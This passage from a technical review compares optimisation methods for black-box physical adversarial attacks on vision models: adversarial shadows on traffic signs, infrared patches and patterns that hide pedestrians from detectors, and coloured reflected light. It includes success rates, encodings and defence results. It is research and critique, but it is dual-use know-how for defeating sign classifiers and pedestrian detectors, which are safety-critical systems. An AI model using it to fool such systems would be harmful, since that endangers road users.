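| Lightness factor *k* | LISA success | LISA mean queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 26.6 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 38.4 | 95.14% | 112.8 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 91.2 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
| 0.50 | 96.04% | 137.0 | 87.15% | 155.9 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% | 195.9 | 80.36% | 232.0 |
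| 0.70 | 72.71% | 293.4 | 66.73% | 343.4 |

The mean query counts cover only successful attacks, so they understate how much harder it is to attack with faint shadows. On LISA, the success rate dropped by 10 points between *k* = 0.65 and *k* = 0.70, but the mean fell slightly, from 306.7 to 293.4 queries, probably because attacks on the hardest images failed and were excluded.

Shadows with more edges succeeded more often:

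| Number of edges | Coordinates | LISA success | GTSRB success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 97.95% | 90.80% |
| 5 | 10 | 98.91% | 93.72% |
| 7 | 14 | 99.45% | 96.83% |
| 9 | 18 | 99.59% | 97.59% |

On GTSRB, increasing the shadow's edges from three to nine cut the failure rate from 9.2% to 2.4%, even though the swarm had three times as many coordinates to search. Many of the triangle's failures therefore probably came from the limits of the shape rather than a poor search. Zhong and colleagues kept the triangle because shadows with many edges look unnatural. The triangle's results in this comparison differ from the main results by about 0.3 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much the attack varies between runs.

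The low query counts suggest that adversarial shadows are common. A 32-by-32 image allows about 178 million triangles, and a search would need luck or very good guidance to find a one-in-a-million triangle in 91 queries. The low counts also make it unclear how much the swarm contributed. A swarm of 30 would use 91 queries in about three iterations, and a swarm of 10 in about nine. On LISA with *k* = 0.20, the mean of 26.6 queries is less than one pass through a swarm of 30. If the swarm was that large, many of the successful triangles came from the random starting population.

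An attacker who drew triangles at random would also need 91 queries on average if one triangle in 91 fooled the model. Zhong and colleagues don't report a random-search baseline. In Berger and colleagues' attack on text classifiers, random replacement needed far fewer queries than a swarm when the constraints were loose.

The comparison also lacks a tuned gradient estimator. A fair test would give each method the same images, loss, value of *k* and number of queries, and would let the gradient estimator use steps of about one pixel. Each full gradient takes 12 queries, so the estimator could take seven steps in the 91 queries that the swarm needed on LISA, which might or might not be enough. The swarm's success shows that adversarial shadows exist and that PSO can find them with few queries, but not that PSO needs fewer queries than the alternatives.

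### Videos of real signs

For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues filmed shadows on real signs. They made one video outdoors in sunlight and four in a dark stairwell, using a torch instead of the sun.

| Setting | True sign | Frames | Misclassified | Most common wrong label | Share of frames with that label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoors | Speed limit 25 | 220 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 95.91% |
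| Indoors | Speed limit 25 | 100 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 88% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 30 | 100 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 93% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 35 | 100 | 95% | Speed limit 30 | 71% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 45 | 100 | 100% | Signal Ahead | 76% |

The wrong label was fairly stable, so a system that takes a majority vote over several frames would have been wrong in all five videos. An attacker can't choose that label in advance. Zhong and colleagues suspect that shadows change an image in too few ways for an explicitly targeted attack.

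The 620 frames come from only five videos, all of US speed limit signs. Even if the five videos were a random sample of signs and conditions, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. Zhong and colleagues also report no videos of the same signs without a shadow or with a randomly placed one, so it isn't clear how many of the errors required an optimised shadow.

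The outdoor test used a hand-drawn box to crop the sign from each frame before classification, so it didn't include a detector, which might miss the sign or crop it differently. The attack also needs a single strong light source, since weak or multiple lights make the shadow too faint.

### Training on random shadows

Adversarial training had held up best in Uesato and colleagues' retests, but using it against the shadow attack would mean running the swarm on every training image in every pass through the training data. Zhong and colleagues considered this too slow, so they gave each training image one shadow with random corners and a random *k*. They then attacked the retrained classifiers with *k* = 0.43.

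| | LISA, original | LISA, retrained | GTSRB, original | GTSRB, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.63% | 99.56% | 99.00% | 98.91% |
| Attack failure rate | 1.73% | 40.93% | 9.53% | 25.57% |
| Mean queries per success | 91 | 850 | 127 | 465 |

The defence lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on each dataset. Successful attacks then took about nine times as much search effort on LISA and nearly four times as much on GTSRB. Such a large gain for so little loss of accuracy is consistent with the idea that the original models failed on a fair share of ordinary shadows, not just a few carefully chosen ones.

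But the attack still succeeded on about 59% of the LISA images and 74% of the GTSRB images. Zhong and colleagues tested the retrained models only on digital images, so the effect on real signs is unknown.

The failure rates are also upper limits on robustness, since the swarm may have missed some adversarial shadows. Misses are more likely after retraining, when adversarial triangles seem to be rarer and the searches run longer. A model's owner could check the surviving images with the coarse grid of 41,664 triangles described earlier, and each image found to have an adversarial triangle would lower the 41% or 26% failure rate.

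## Representing on-off choices, grids and fixed colours in a swarm

The swarm update subtracts one position from another and adds part of the difference to the particle's own position. This makes sense for column numbers, because a corner halfway between columns 10 and 20 is at column 15. But there is no halfway point between off and on for a grid cell, or between the second and third colours on a list. To use a swarm on such parameters, an attacker needs a rule that turns the swarm's continuous numbers into permitted choices.

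### Rounding and thresholds

The simplest way to represent an on-off cell is to let the swarm move a continuous value between 0 and 1, and to draw the cell as on if the value is at least 0.5. The swarm's update rule doesn't change.

The drawback is that many different particles produce the same design. The values (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.8) both give on, off, on, so the attacker learns nothing new from querying the second. A particle can also produce the same design in consecutive iterations. If the cell values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each moves by 0.01 in a random direction, each cell has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold. A nine-cell grid then stays unchanged with probability 0.99⁹, or 91%, and a 36-cell grid with probability 70%. With steps of 0.1, these probabilities fall to 39% and 2%. Swarms take smaller steps as they converge, so repeated queries are most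 common late in the search.

An attacker can avoid repeat queries by storing each design's score and reusing it when the design recurs. If the score is an average over random transformations, scoring a design again adds some information, but those queries are more useful on the leading candidates.

Thresholds also affect where the search starts. If each of 36 cells is on with probability ½, a random pattern has about 18 cells on, and only about one in 500 has nine or fewer. A swarm of 50 random particles has roughly a 9% chance of containing even one pattern that sparse. An attacker who wants small perturbations should therefore start with lower probabilities.

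### Velocity as a probability

In 1997, Kennedy and Eberhart published binary PSO, in which every position is a string of zeros and ones. The velocity remains an ordinary number and follows the usual update, but the program no longer adds it to the position. It sets the probability that the cell is on:

$$P(\text{cell on}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}.$$

Suppose a cell is off and has zero velocity, but is on in both the personal best and the group best. With pulls of 0.8 and 0.7 towards them, its velocity becomes 1.5, so it turns on with probability 0.82. The documentation of PySwarms, a Python library for swarm search, gives the same formula for its binary version.

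Poli and colleagues describe a 1998 comparison of binary PSO with genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidates, on randomly generated on-off problems. They report that only binary PSO reached the global optimum in every trial.

Even so, *Binary Particle Swarm Optimisation With Improved Scaling Behaviour* (Gorse, 2013) lists several objections to the rule. A large velocity no longer means rapid change, since a cell with a velocity of 4 is on 98% of the time and hardly ever changes. The new value also doesn't depend directly on the old one. If nothing limits the velocity, a cell can get stuck, because at a velocity of 10 it turns off only about once in 22,000 draws.

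Lowering the inertia weight during the search helps an ordinary swarm settle, but it makes a binary swarm less stable. If a cell is on in the particle and in both remembered patterns, the pulls on it are zero. With an inertia weight of 0.4, a velocity of 4 then shrinks to 1.6, 0.64 and 0.26, and the probability that the cell stays on drops from 98% to 83%, 65% and 56%. The pulls return as soon as the cell turns off, but by then the particle has left a pattern that the whole swarm had converged on.

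### Replacing arithmetic with logic

Boolean PSO, which Afshinmanesh and Marandi proposed in 2005, uses only binary values. A velocity of 1 flips a cell, and 0 leaves it unchanged. The method replaces subtraction with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 wherever two patterns differ. Random masks then select which of these differences enter the velocity.

Suppose the current pattern is 10110, the personal best is 10011 and the group best is 00110. The current pattern differs from the personal best in cells 3 and 5, and from the group best in cell 1. If the masks let through cells 3 and 1, the velocity is 10100 and the new pattern is 00010. This pattern takes its first cell from the group best, its third from the personal best and the rest from the current pattern.

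When all three patterns agree on a cell, only a leftover velocity can flip it. Gorse therefore added noise that sets each velocity bit to 1 with probability 0.01. The table shows the median result on the hardest of four mathematical test functions, which has a minimum of 0.

| On-off parameters | Binary PSO | Boolean PSO | Boolean PSO with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
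| 200 | 3,472 | 9,944 | 8.96 |
| 1,000 | 682 million | 53 million | 1,177 |

The noise made a very large difference with 200 or more parameters but hardly any with 60. The infrared attacks described below have only 9 and 36 on-off cells, so the choice of rule might not matter much for them. But each of Gorse's runs used 100 particles for 1,000 iterations, or 100,000 evaluations, and the rules could rank differently after a few hundred evaluations.

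### Colours from a list and limits on a range

Rounding is a poor way to handle a fixed list of colours because their numbering is arbitrary. Instead, the swarm can search over a separate score for each colour, and the attacker uses the colour with the highest score. The swarm can also search over red, green and blue values, where a point between two colours represents an intermediate colour, and the result is then replaced with the closest colour on the list. If the list is short, the attacker can also run a separate search for each colour.

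Some parameters vary continuously but only within a range. Projection moves any value outside the range to the nearest permitted one, so if the limit is 4.5 pixels, offsets of 4.8 and 9 both become 4.5. Like rounding, this produces duplicates. A particle can also stay at the limit for several iterations, because its velocity still points outwards unless the program resets it.

### HOTCOLD Block: a small grid and several positions

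Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, tested whether warm or cool patches can hide people from infrared detectors. The camera sees each patch as a plain block, so the attack can optimise only its size, shape and position. They rejected gradient descent because these values are discrete and the renderer is hard to differentiate, and chose PSO after seeing it used in the shadow attack.

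The patch shape is a 3-by-3 grid of on-off cells, which has 2⁹ = 512 possible states. A particle contains the nine cells and the x and y coordinates of each patch's top-left corner, so seven patches of the same shape require 9 + 14 = 23 numbers. The loss is the detector's confidence plus a penalty whenever the total patch area grows.

Wei and colleagues don't say in the paper how their 100 particles' velocities are converted into zeros and ones, so the attack isn't evidence for any of the rules above.

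The encoding can also describe the same design in several ways. A patch with only one cell switched on can have that cell in any of the grid's nine places, and moving the patch's corner keeps the design the same. More seriously, seven identical patches can be listed in 7! = 5,040 orders. If one particle lists two patches at columns 10 and 50, and the group best lists them at 50 and 10, the designs are identical, but a pull of 0.5 toward the group best moves both patches to column 30, where they overlap. Sorting the patches before each update would mostly prevent this.

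Wei and colleagues compared the swarm with two baselines on the YOLOv5 detector. One placed the patches at random, and the other also placed them at random but had a person prevent overlaps. The table gives the attack success rates with seven patches.

| Side of the grid (share of the person's height) | Random | Random without overlaps | Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 26.2% |
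| 8% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 29.7% | 25.7% | 56.9% |
| 12% | 37.9% | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| 14% | 45.1% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| 16% | 64.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Average | 33.7% | 46.5% | 57.6% |

Preventing overlaps raised the average by 12.8 points, and the swarm added another 11.1. The swarm's advantage was largest for small patches. At sizes of 12% and above, a random layout without overlaps did about as well. Across all 42 combinations of patch number and size, the swarm beat both baselines in 38, tied with the better baseline in one and lost narrowly in three.

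The comparison probably overstates the swarm's advantage, because Wei and colleagues don't say how many random layouts they tried per image. If they tried one, they compared a single draw with the best of many. If every image had the same 46.5% chance of success on each draw, a second draw would raise the success rate to 71%. Some images are harder to attack than others, so the real gain would be smaller. The best of 100 random layouts would still be a much fairer baseline.

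In physical tests, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at 1 and 2 metres, but only around 34% at longer range. These figures come from 112 images from eight videos.

Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, reproduced HOTCOLD Block as a baseline for their own attack and got a success rate of 37.3% on digital images, with an average of 694 queries. They blame the nine-cell grid for restricting the search. Their own swarm, which adjusts the centre and two axes of an ellipse, succeeded every time with an average of 2.6 queries. That is too few for a swarm to have improved on its starting guesses, so most random ellipses must have worked, and the choice of shape clearly mattered far more than the search.

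Tiliwalidi and colleagues also say that ZOO's gradients would explode in their attack, mainly because of the Boolean test for whether the shape lies inside the permitted area. Zhong and colleagues suggested the same explanation for shadows, and neither group gives measurements to support it.

Retraining worked much better against HOTCOLD Block than against shadows. Before retraining, four patches at 12% cut YOLOv5's average precision, which reflects both missed people and false detections, from 94.8% to 43.0%. After training on attacked images, the detector scored 94.9% without the attack and 91.6% with it.

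### Reflected light: shape, colour and a third pull

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied coloured patches of reflected light in *RFLA*. Each particle contains the centre and radius of a circle, a transparency, three colour values, and one or more angles that set the corners of a shape on the circle.

For a triangle, two angles give two corners on the circle, and the third corner lies directly opposite the first. For a rectangle, the other two corners lie opposite the first two. This encoding can't produce a tangled or collapsed outline unless two points coincide. But one side of the triangle is always a diameter, so by Thales' theorem the encoding allows only right triangles, whereas the shadow attack could use any triangle.

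Each of 50 circles carries 50 versions of the shape, with different angles, colours and transparencies. Each circle's velocity includes the usual pulls towards the personal best and the group best, plus a third towards the circle whose 50 versions have the lowest total score. This third pull favours places where many versions work over places where a single version works very well. Wang and colleagues don't report results without it, so its contribution is unknown.

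They set the inertia weight to 0.7298 and let each of the three pulls range up to 2.05. The standard recipe with this inertia weight has only two pulls, of up to about 1.5 each, so the combined pull here is about twice as strong as usual. The speed limits probably keep the particles under control. They also suit each parameter's units, allowing changes per step of 5 pixels for the centre, 10 degrees for an angle, 5 levels out of 255 for a colour and 0.05 for the transparency.

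On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and six classifiers, triangles succeeded 98.0% of the time on average, rectangles 99.2% and hexagons 99.5%. But the search can use up to 500,000 queries per photograph, because each of its 200 iterations can test 2,500 images (50 circles with 50 shapes each). Wang and colleagues don't report how many queries the search actually used, so it can't be compared on that measure with the shadow attack, which used about a hundred.

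The differences were larger on 200 images of stop signs, with a mask that kept the light on the sign. The classifier trained on German signs failed on every image with every shape. Against the classifier trained on US signs, the attack succeeded on 68.5% of images with triangles and 92.5% with rectangles. Area may explain this gap, since a rectangle covers exactly twice the area of the triangle with the same angles. The size of the search can't explain it, because both shapes have nine parameters.

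Colour made less difference. With white light only, triangles still succeeded on 95.1% of the photographs, compared with 81.5% for a random search over position and shape. Attempts to produce a specific wrong label succeeded only about 21% of the time on the one classifier tested, probably because a single plain colour offers too little control. Zhong and colleagues had suspected a similar limit for shadows.

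On a computer, the swarm can pick any of 16.7 million colours. For the physical test, Wang and colleagues had seven coloured sheets plus white light. Light reflected through a sheet differs in colour from the sheet itself, so they measured the reflected colours and used those in the search. They held the colour fixed during each search, so the swarm never had to choose from a list of colours.

This test used rectangles in eight colours on printed copies of six photographs, giving 48 images per light source. The classifier was fooled by 39 of the 48 (81.25%) with sunlight and 42 (87.5%) with a torch. Two classifiers that the search had never queried gave the same percentages. The test covered only six photographs. Printing alone may also cause some errors, so the error rate on the same prints without the light would be a useful comparison.

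### One infrared pattern for every pedestrian

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the swarm for a harder task, finding a single cold pattern that works on every pedestrian in a dataset. The pattern is a 6-by-6 grid of on-off blocks with curved edges. The on-off choices alone allow 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion.

Each edge is a quadratic Bézier curve, which three points define. The endpoints $P_0$ and $P_2$ are fixed corners of the grid, and the control point $P_1$ starts at the middle of the edge and moves at right angles to it by an offset δ. With *n* for a vector of length 1 in that direction, the curve is a straight line plus a bend:

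$$B(t) = P_0 + t\,(P_2 - P_0) + 2t(1-t)\,\delta\, n, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At *t* = ½ the curve lies δ/2 away from the straight edge. If the offset exceeds half the grid spacing *d*, neighbouring curves may collide. Hu and colleagues therefore project every offset into the range from −0.45*d* to 0.45*d*:

$$\delta' = \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\min(|\delta|,\, 0.45d).$$

With a spacing of 10 pixels, an offset of −6.2 becomes −4.5, and the edge bends by 2.25 pixels at most. The program repairs the on-off part more simply, by converting each cell's value to 0 or 1 before rendering. Hu and colleagues don't give the threshold or say whether the particle keeps the unrounded value.

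Their velocity update is unusual because its "random" multipliers are both fixed at 0.5. With their other settings it becomes

$$v \leftarrow 0.9v + 0.8\,(b - p) + 0.7\,(g - p).$$

Tiliwalidi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this attack, describe the multipliers as random numbers between 0 and 1 but also set both to 0.5. With fixed multipliers, chance affects only the starting positions and the scores. Poli and colleagues write that researchers believe random multipliers are critical to how PSO searches. No one has tested whether restoring the randomness would improve this attack.

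Fixed pulls also make the on-off cells change abruptly. If the threshold is 0.5 and the particle keeps only the rounded value, a cell at rest flips whenever either remembered pattern disagrees with it, because a pull of 0.7 or 0.8 is enough to cross the threshold. With the original random multipliers, it would flip only some of the time.

The swarm has 50 particles and runs for 10 iterations, so it tries on the order of 500 designs, or about one in 140 million of the possible grids. The particles have little time to settle. If the best positions stayed fixed, a particle with these settings would swing around them, and its swings would shrink by only about 5% per iteration, to about 59% of their original size after ten. The attack makes far more than 500 queries, because it scores every design on every image in the dataset under several random transformations.

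An attack succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence in a previously detected person below 0.5. The search produced a separate pattern for each combination of dataset and detector. The table gives the average success rate over all nine detectors and the results for three of them.

| Dataset | Average of nine | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | DETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLIR v1_3 | 58.75% | 89.91% | 62.42% | 20.20% |
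| FLIR v2 | 63.44% | 94.78% | 47.27% | 36.69% |
| LLVIP | 72.12% | 91.49% | 45.45% | 61.54% |
| MFNet | 77.90% | 94.92% | 86.21% | 46.83% |
| M3FD | 52.59% | 83.74% | 35.66% | 12.84% |

DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other. It was also the hardest detector for HOTCOLD Block to fool, with a success rate of only 4.5%. Both teams suggest that the transformer makes DETR more robust, but neither isolated its effect from other differences between the detectors. On LLVIP, the attack success rate was 61.54% against DETR, higher than against YOLOv3, so the protection isn't reliable.

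The evaluation tested each pattern on the same images used to optimise it, which could have inflated the results. The effect seems small for YOLOv3. A pattern optimised on FLIR v1_3 averaged a 49% success rate on the other four datasets, compared with 54% for patterns optimised directly on each dataset.

Hu and colleagues also replaced the swarm with other search methods on FLIR v1_3. Random search reached 55.41%, a genetic algorithm 54.78%, differential evolution (which builds new candidates from differences between old ones) 61.78% and PSO 62.42%. Out of 157 pedestrians, PSO beat differential evolution by one and random search by 11. The small gap to random search suggests that fairly effective patterns are common among the 69 billion.

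The test of more flexible curves is harder to interpret because it may compare results from two different datasets. The reported success rate was 62.42% with quadratic Bézier curves and between 39% and 47% with curves of degree three to six. A higher-degree curve can reproduce any quadratic one, so the best possible result shouldn't get worse, though the search may get harder. But the lower percentages fit whole numbers of pedestrians out of 143, not 157. YOLOv3's results on M3FD also fit 143, and the quadratic curves scored only 35.66% there. If the higher-degree tests used M3FD, the extra flexibility helped.

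In physical tests on YOLOv3, the pattern succeeded 92.59% of the time overall, with the rate falling from 100% at 4.8 metres to 85% at 8.4 metres. The overall rate is 30 percentage points higher than the digital result for the same detector on FLIR v1_3, probably because the staged scenes had people close to the camera and were easier than the dataset. A randomly chosen pattern might also have done well in them. The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, and success in Yong and colleagues' physical trial fell sharply under a stricter one.

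Retraining YOLOv3 on attacked images from MFNet cut the original pattern's success rate from 86.21% to 28.16%. When Hu and colleagues ran the swarm again on the retrained detector, it found a pattern that succeeded 36.89% of the time. The 36.89% rate is the better measure of robustness, but the search tried only about 500 designs, and a longer one might raise the rate.

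## Random search and evolutionary methods compared with swarms

In several of the swarm attacks above, random placement came surprisingly close to matching the swarm's results. Perhaps the swarm's memory and velocity add little, and any direct search would find the same errors. Few experiments have tested this. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) list attacks that use random search, particle swarms and evolutionary methods, but call the effect of the optimiser under-explored in score-based attacks. They cite one earlier comparison of three evolutionary methods, which covered only attacks that change a single pixel.

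### How the alternatives propose and keep candidates

Local random search stores one candidate. At each step it changes a random part of that candidate, submits the result, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Square Attack does this with patches of pixels. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes SimBA, another digital attack, which picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds it to the image or subtracts it. Local random search works for any parameter that a program can change at random, including a set of cells or a colour from a list, because it never averages two candidates.

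A genetic algorithm keeps a population, chooses two parents with good scores, combines parts of them into a child (crossover), and then randomly changes a few of the child's parameters (mutation). This also suits on-off cells and lists, but crossover can break a limit on the number of active cells. Suppose both parents have 16 active cells, and the child takes the left half of the grid from one and the right half from the other. The child can have anywhere from 0 to 32 active cells, so the program has to repair it or exchange equal numbers of active cells between the parents.

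In standard differential evolution, the program picks three members of the population, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*), where *F* is a fixed factor. It copies some coordinates of the result into a fourth member and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one. With *F* = 0.5 and a shadow corner at columns 14, 20 and 10 in the three members, the new column is 14 + 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 19. The steps shrink automatically as the population converges.

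*DeRAG* (2025), which attacks systems that retrieve documents for a language model, describes differential evolution as a method for continuous domains that can also handle discrete ones. But for on-off cells, its formula can return 0.5 or −0.5, so the method's success depends on the rule that converts those numbers back to on or off.

An evolution strategy samples children around its best candidates, usually by adding Gaussian noise, and keeps the best of them. More advanced versions also adapt the step size and learn which coordinates should move together, which could help when optimizing a shadow whose corners interact. An evolution strategy with one parent and one child that flips cells instead of adding noise is a local random search, so evolutionary methods and random search overlap.

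### Near-infrared patterns as sets of cells

In their infrared attack on traffic signs, Zimmer and colleagues used local random search to choose up to *k* small squares to leave unlit. If each square is one pixel wide, a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 possible positions. The renderer leaves the pixels in those squares unchanged and brightens the rest, mostly in the red channel. The brightening is weaker when more ordinary light falls on the sign.

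The search starts with *k* random squares and then repeats three steps:

1. Remove *k(i)* randomly chosen squares from the current set, and add *k(i)* new ones from random positions.
2. Render the new set and submit the image.
3. Keep the new set if its loss is lower, and otherwise go back to the old one.

It ends when the margin loss falls below zero or the budget of *Q* queries runs out. The number of squares to replace at step *i* is

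$$k(i) = \left\lceil \frac{k}{2}\, e^{\frac{\ln(2/k)}{Q}\, i} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{1 - i/Q} \right\rceil.$$

With 64 squares and a budget of 1,000 queries, this gives:

| Step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares replaced | 32 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The formula rounds up, so the number stays at 2 for the last fifth of the search and reaches 1 only when the budget runs out.

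Large changes help find squares that work only in combination. If two particular squares must both be present, a step that draws 32 new squares includes both about once in 1,056 tries, while a step that draws two does so once in 523,776. But large changes are also more likely to remove squares the attack already depends on. If ten of the current 64 squares are essential, a step that replaces 32 leaves all ten in place only about once in 2,300 tries, while a step that replaces two does so 71% of the time. The schedule therefore starts with large changes to explore and moves to smaller ones to refine.

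In the published algorithm, a new square can land on one already in the set, so the set can shrink but never grow. The first accepted step loses about one square from a set of 64 but about 144 from a set of 768, so a search that starts with 768 squares soon uses far fewer.

### Head-to-head tests

Zimmer and colleagues compared their search with three others on two tasks. The first was an untargeted attack on a classifier of German traffic signs, with 25 GTSRB images from each of 43 classes. The ambient light was a dim 10 lux, where infrared has its strongest effect. The second was a hiding attack on the detector YOLOv8, with 225 images from Mapillary, a worldwide dataset of street scenes. The table gives averages over six values of *k* between 64 and 768.

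| Search method | GTSRB success | GTSRB mean queries | YOLOv8 success | YOLOv8 mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local random search | 90.6% | 123.4 | 98.3% | 56.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 88.8% | 154.9 | 90.1% | 152.9 |
| Evolution strategy | 87.2% | 162.0 | 87.2% | 171.9 |
| Particle swarm | 86.4% | 150.4 | 91.8% | 99.4 |
| One random pattern | 45.4% | 1.0 | 67.4% | 1.0 |

Local random search had the best average on both tasks. Its lead over the genetic algorithm was only 1.8 percentage points on GTSRB, or about 19 of the 1,075 images, but much larger on YOLOv8. The plots don't show how much results varied across repeated runs for either task.

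Zimmer and colleagues emphasise that their GTSRB success rate is twice that of random placement, but random placement had one query per image, while the other methods could use hundreds. Like the HOTCOLD Block comparison, this one lacks a baseline that keeps drawing new random patterns until the query budget runs out. Zimmer and colleagues call such a search intractable, especially for targeted attacks, but they don't include it in their plots.

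The query counts should also be read with care because they seem to include failed attacks at 1,000 queries each. Zimmer and colleagues don't state the budget for this test, but they used 1,000 in a later one, and the results are consistent with that figure. At each of the six values of *k* on GTSRB, the swarm's mean is 11 to 22 queries above what its failures alone would contribute. If so, failures account for 94 of the 123.4 queries in local random search's GTSRB average.

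Among successful attacks, however, the swarm used fewer queries, about 17 on GTSRB and 19 on YOLOv8, compared with about 32 and 40 for local random search. But the swarm failed more often, and part of the gap exists because local random search also succeeded on harder images, which take more queries. Since 17 queries is less than one pass through a swarm of 20, many of the swarm's successes probably came from its random starting population.

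The schedule for reducing the number of squares replaced at each step mattered less than its design suggests. With 64 squares on GTSRB, successful local random searches ended after about 45 queries on average, when each step still replaced 28 squares. The finer adjustments late in the schedule can therefore have helped only with the harder images. On most of the others, the search was closer to repeated random drawing than the word "local" implies.

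The results also change with the number of squares:

| Maximum squares | GTSRB, local random search | GTSRB, swarm | YOLOv8, local random search | YOLOv8, swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 85.7% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 87.9% | 97.1% | 87.4% |
| 256 | 91.8% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| 384 | 92.2% | 88.0% | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| 512 | 93.8% | 86.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 768 | 90.7% | 82.0% | 100% | 98.7% |

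As the number of squares rises, the gap between the two methods widens from 0.3 to 8.7 points on GTSRB but narrows from 19.6 to 1.3 points on YOLOv8. With 512 squares on YOLOv8, the swarm also used fewer queries, 19.3 against 30.7.

On GTSRB, changing the size of the squares had a larger effect than replacing local random search with a genetic algorithm. In a targeted test that kept the number of covered pixels equal, local random search averaged 83.3% success with squares one pixel wide, 88.4% with two and 75.5% with four.

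Zimmer and colleagues also compared their whole attack with HOTCOLD Block, which uses a swarm, and with a white-box infrared attack. With squares two pixels wide, local random search succeeded on 95.07% of GTSRB images after 68.31 queries on average. HOTCOLD Block succeeded on 82.6% and the white-box attack on 74.6%, both with a mean of exactly 200.0 queries. These two attacks probably ran for a fixed 200 queries, in which case their means aren't comparable with that of random search. The three attacks also draw different shapes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect.

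### Velocity and the order of the cells

One plausible reason for the swarm's failures is the ordering problem that also affects HOTCOLD Block's patches. A set of squares has no order, but a program that stores it as a list would pull each square towards the square with the same index in the group best's list.

The program could instead use one number for each of the 1,024 cells. Subtraction then compares values for the same cell, but the number of active cells can change at every step, so the program has to enforce the limit separately. Local random search avoids both problems because every set it proposes is within the limit.

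This explanation is incomplete. Neighbouring squares cover nearly the same part of a sign, so moving towards a good region could still help. If unordered squares were the main problem, the swarm should also fall further behind as the number of squares grows. That happened on GTSRB, but the opposite happened on YOLOv8.

Poor tuning could produce the same combination of quick successes and frequent failures, for example if the swarm converged too early and used its remaining queries on near-copies of one pattern. Zimmer and colleagues don't report the swarm's size, inertia weight or encoding, or the settings for the genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy. Their own method has a schedule designed for this problem and tied to the query budget. A fairer test would tune every method on separate images and restart the swarm whenever it stopped improving.

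The result may not carry over to a triangular shadow. Its six coordinates are ordered numbers, and averaging two similar triangles gives another triangle that darkens much the same area. A triangle's corners can be listed in only six orders, compared with about 10⁸⁹ for 64 squares. A swarm's pulls should therefore be more informative for a shadow than for a set of squares. Local random search could still work well on shadows by redrawing one corner or moving it a few pixels at each step, but nobody has compared the two methods on shadows.

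Earlier results also suggest that the ranking depends on whether the parameters are continuous or discrete. The swarm clearly outperformed random search in the reflected-light attack, whose parameters are mainly continuous, but its lead was smaller in the thermal attack, which uses a grid of on-off blocks.

### Checks from text and sparse pixel attacks

Attacks on text classifiers are a useful check because replacing a word is a categorical choice. In the tests that Berger and colleagues collected, each particle in the swarm is a whole sentence, and its velocity determines when a word changes to a different one. The genetic algorithm builds a child by taking each word from one of two parents. The tests covered movie reviews and SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges how two sentences relate. The table gives the SNLI results for attacks with no limits on changes in meaning.

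| Method | Success | Mean queries | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | 100% | 422 | 5.9% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 815 | 6.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 99.9% | 999 | 6.4% |
| Repeated random replacement | 99.9% | 7 | 16.3% |

Neither population method improved on greedy search, which picks the best single replacement at each step. Random replacement used far fewer queries but changed about two and a half times as many words. An attacker who only wants to cause an error may not need a population method, but one who also wants to keep the change small gets some benefit from the extra queries.

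With limits on changes in meaning, the swarm fooled the model on 20.0% of SNLI examples using 1,262 queries, while greedy search fooled it on 19.9% using seven. On movie reviews, beam search, which keeps the eight best partial solutions at each step, nearly matched the swarm's success rate with 175 queries, about a fourteenth as many as the swarm used. But the methods were not held to the same query budget, and the limits on meaning left almost no candidates to search, whereas a large grid of cells has many.

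Sparse pixel attacks are closer to the near-infrared problem, since they choose a small set of pixels to change. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, developed an evolutionary method that tries to fool the model while keeping the change small. It ranks candidates by three rules:

- A candidate that fools the model beats one that doesn't.
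- If both fool it, the smaller change wins.
- If neither does, the lower loss wins.

Crossover exchanges equal numbers of pixels between two candidates, so the number in each stays the same. Mutation then replaces some of the child's pixels with new ones. Each changed pixel has a value of −1, 0 or 1 in each colour channel, and a pixel with three zeros is no longer part of the perturbation. The search started with 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

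Williams and Li compared this with Sparse-RS, a random search over pixel sets. They modified Sparse-RS to use the same ranking rules. Both methods used their full budget, 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. The table covers two classifiers with adversarial training and one without.

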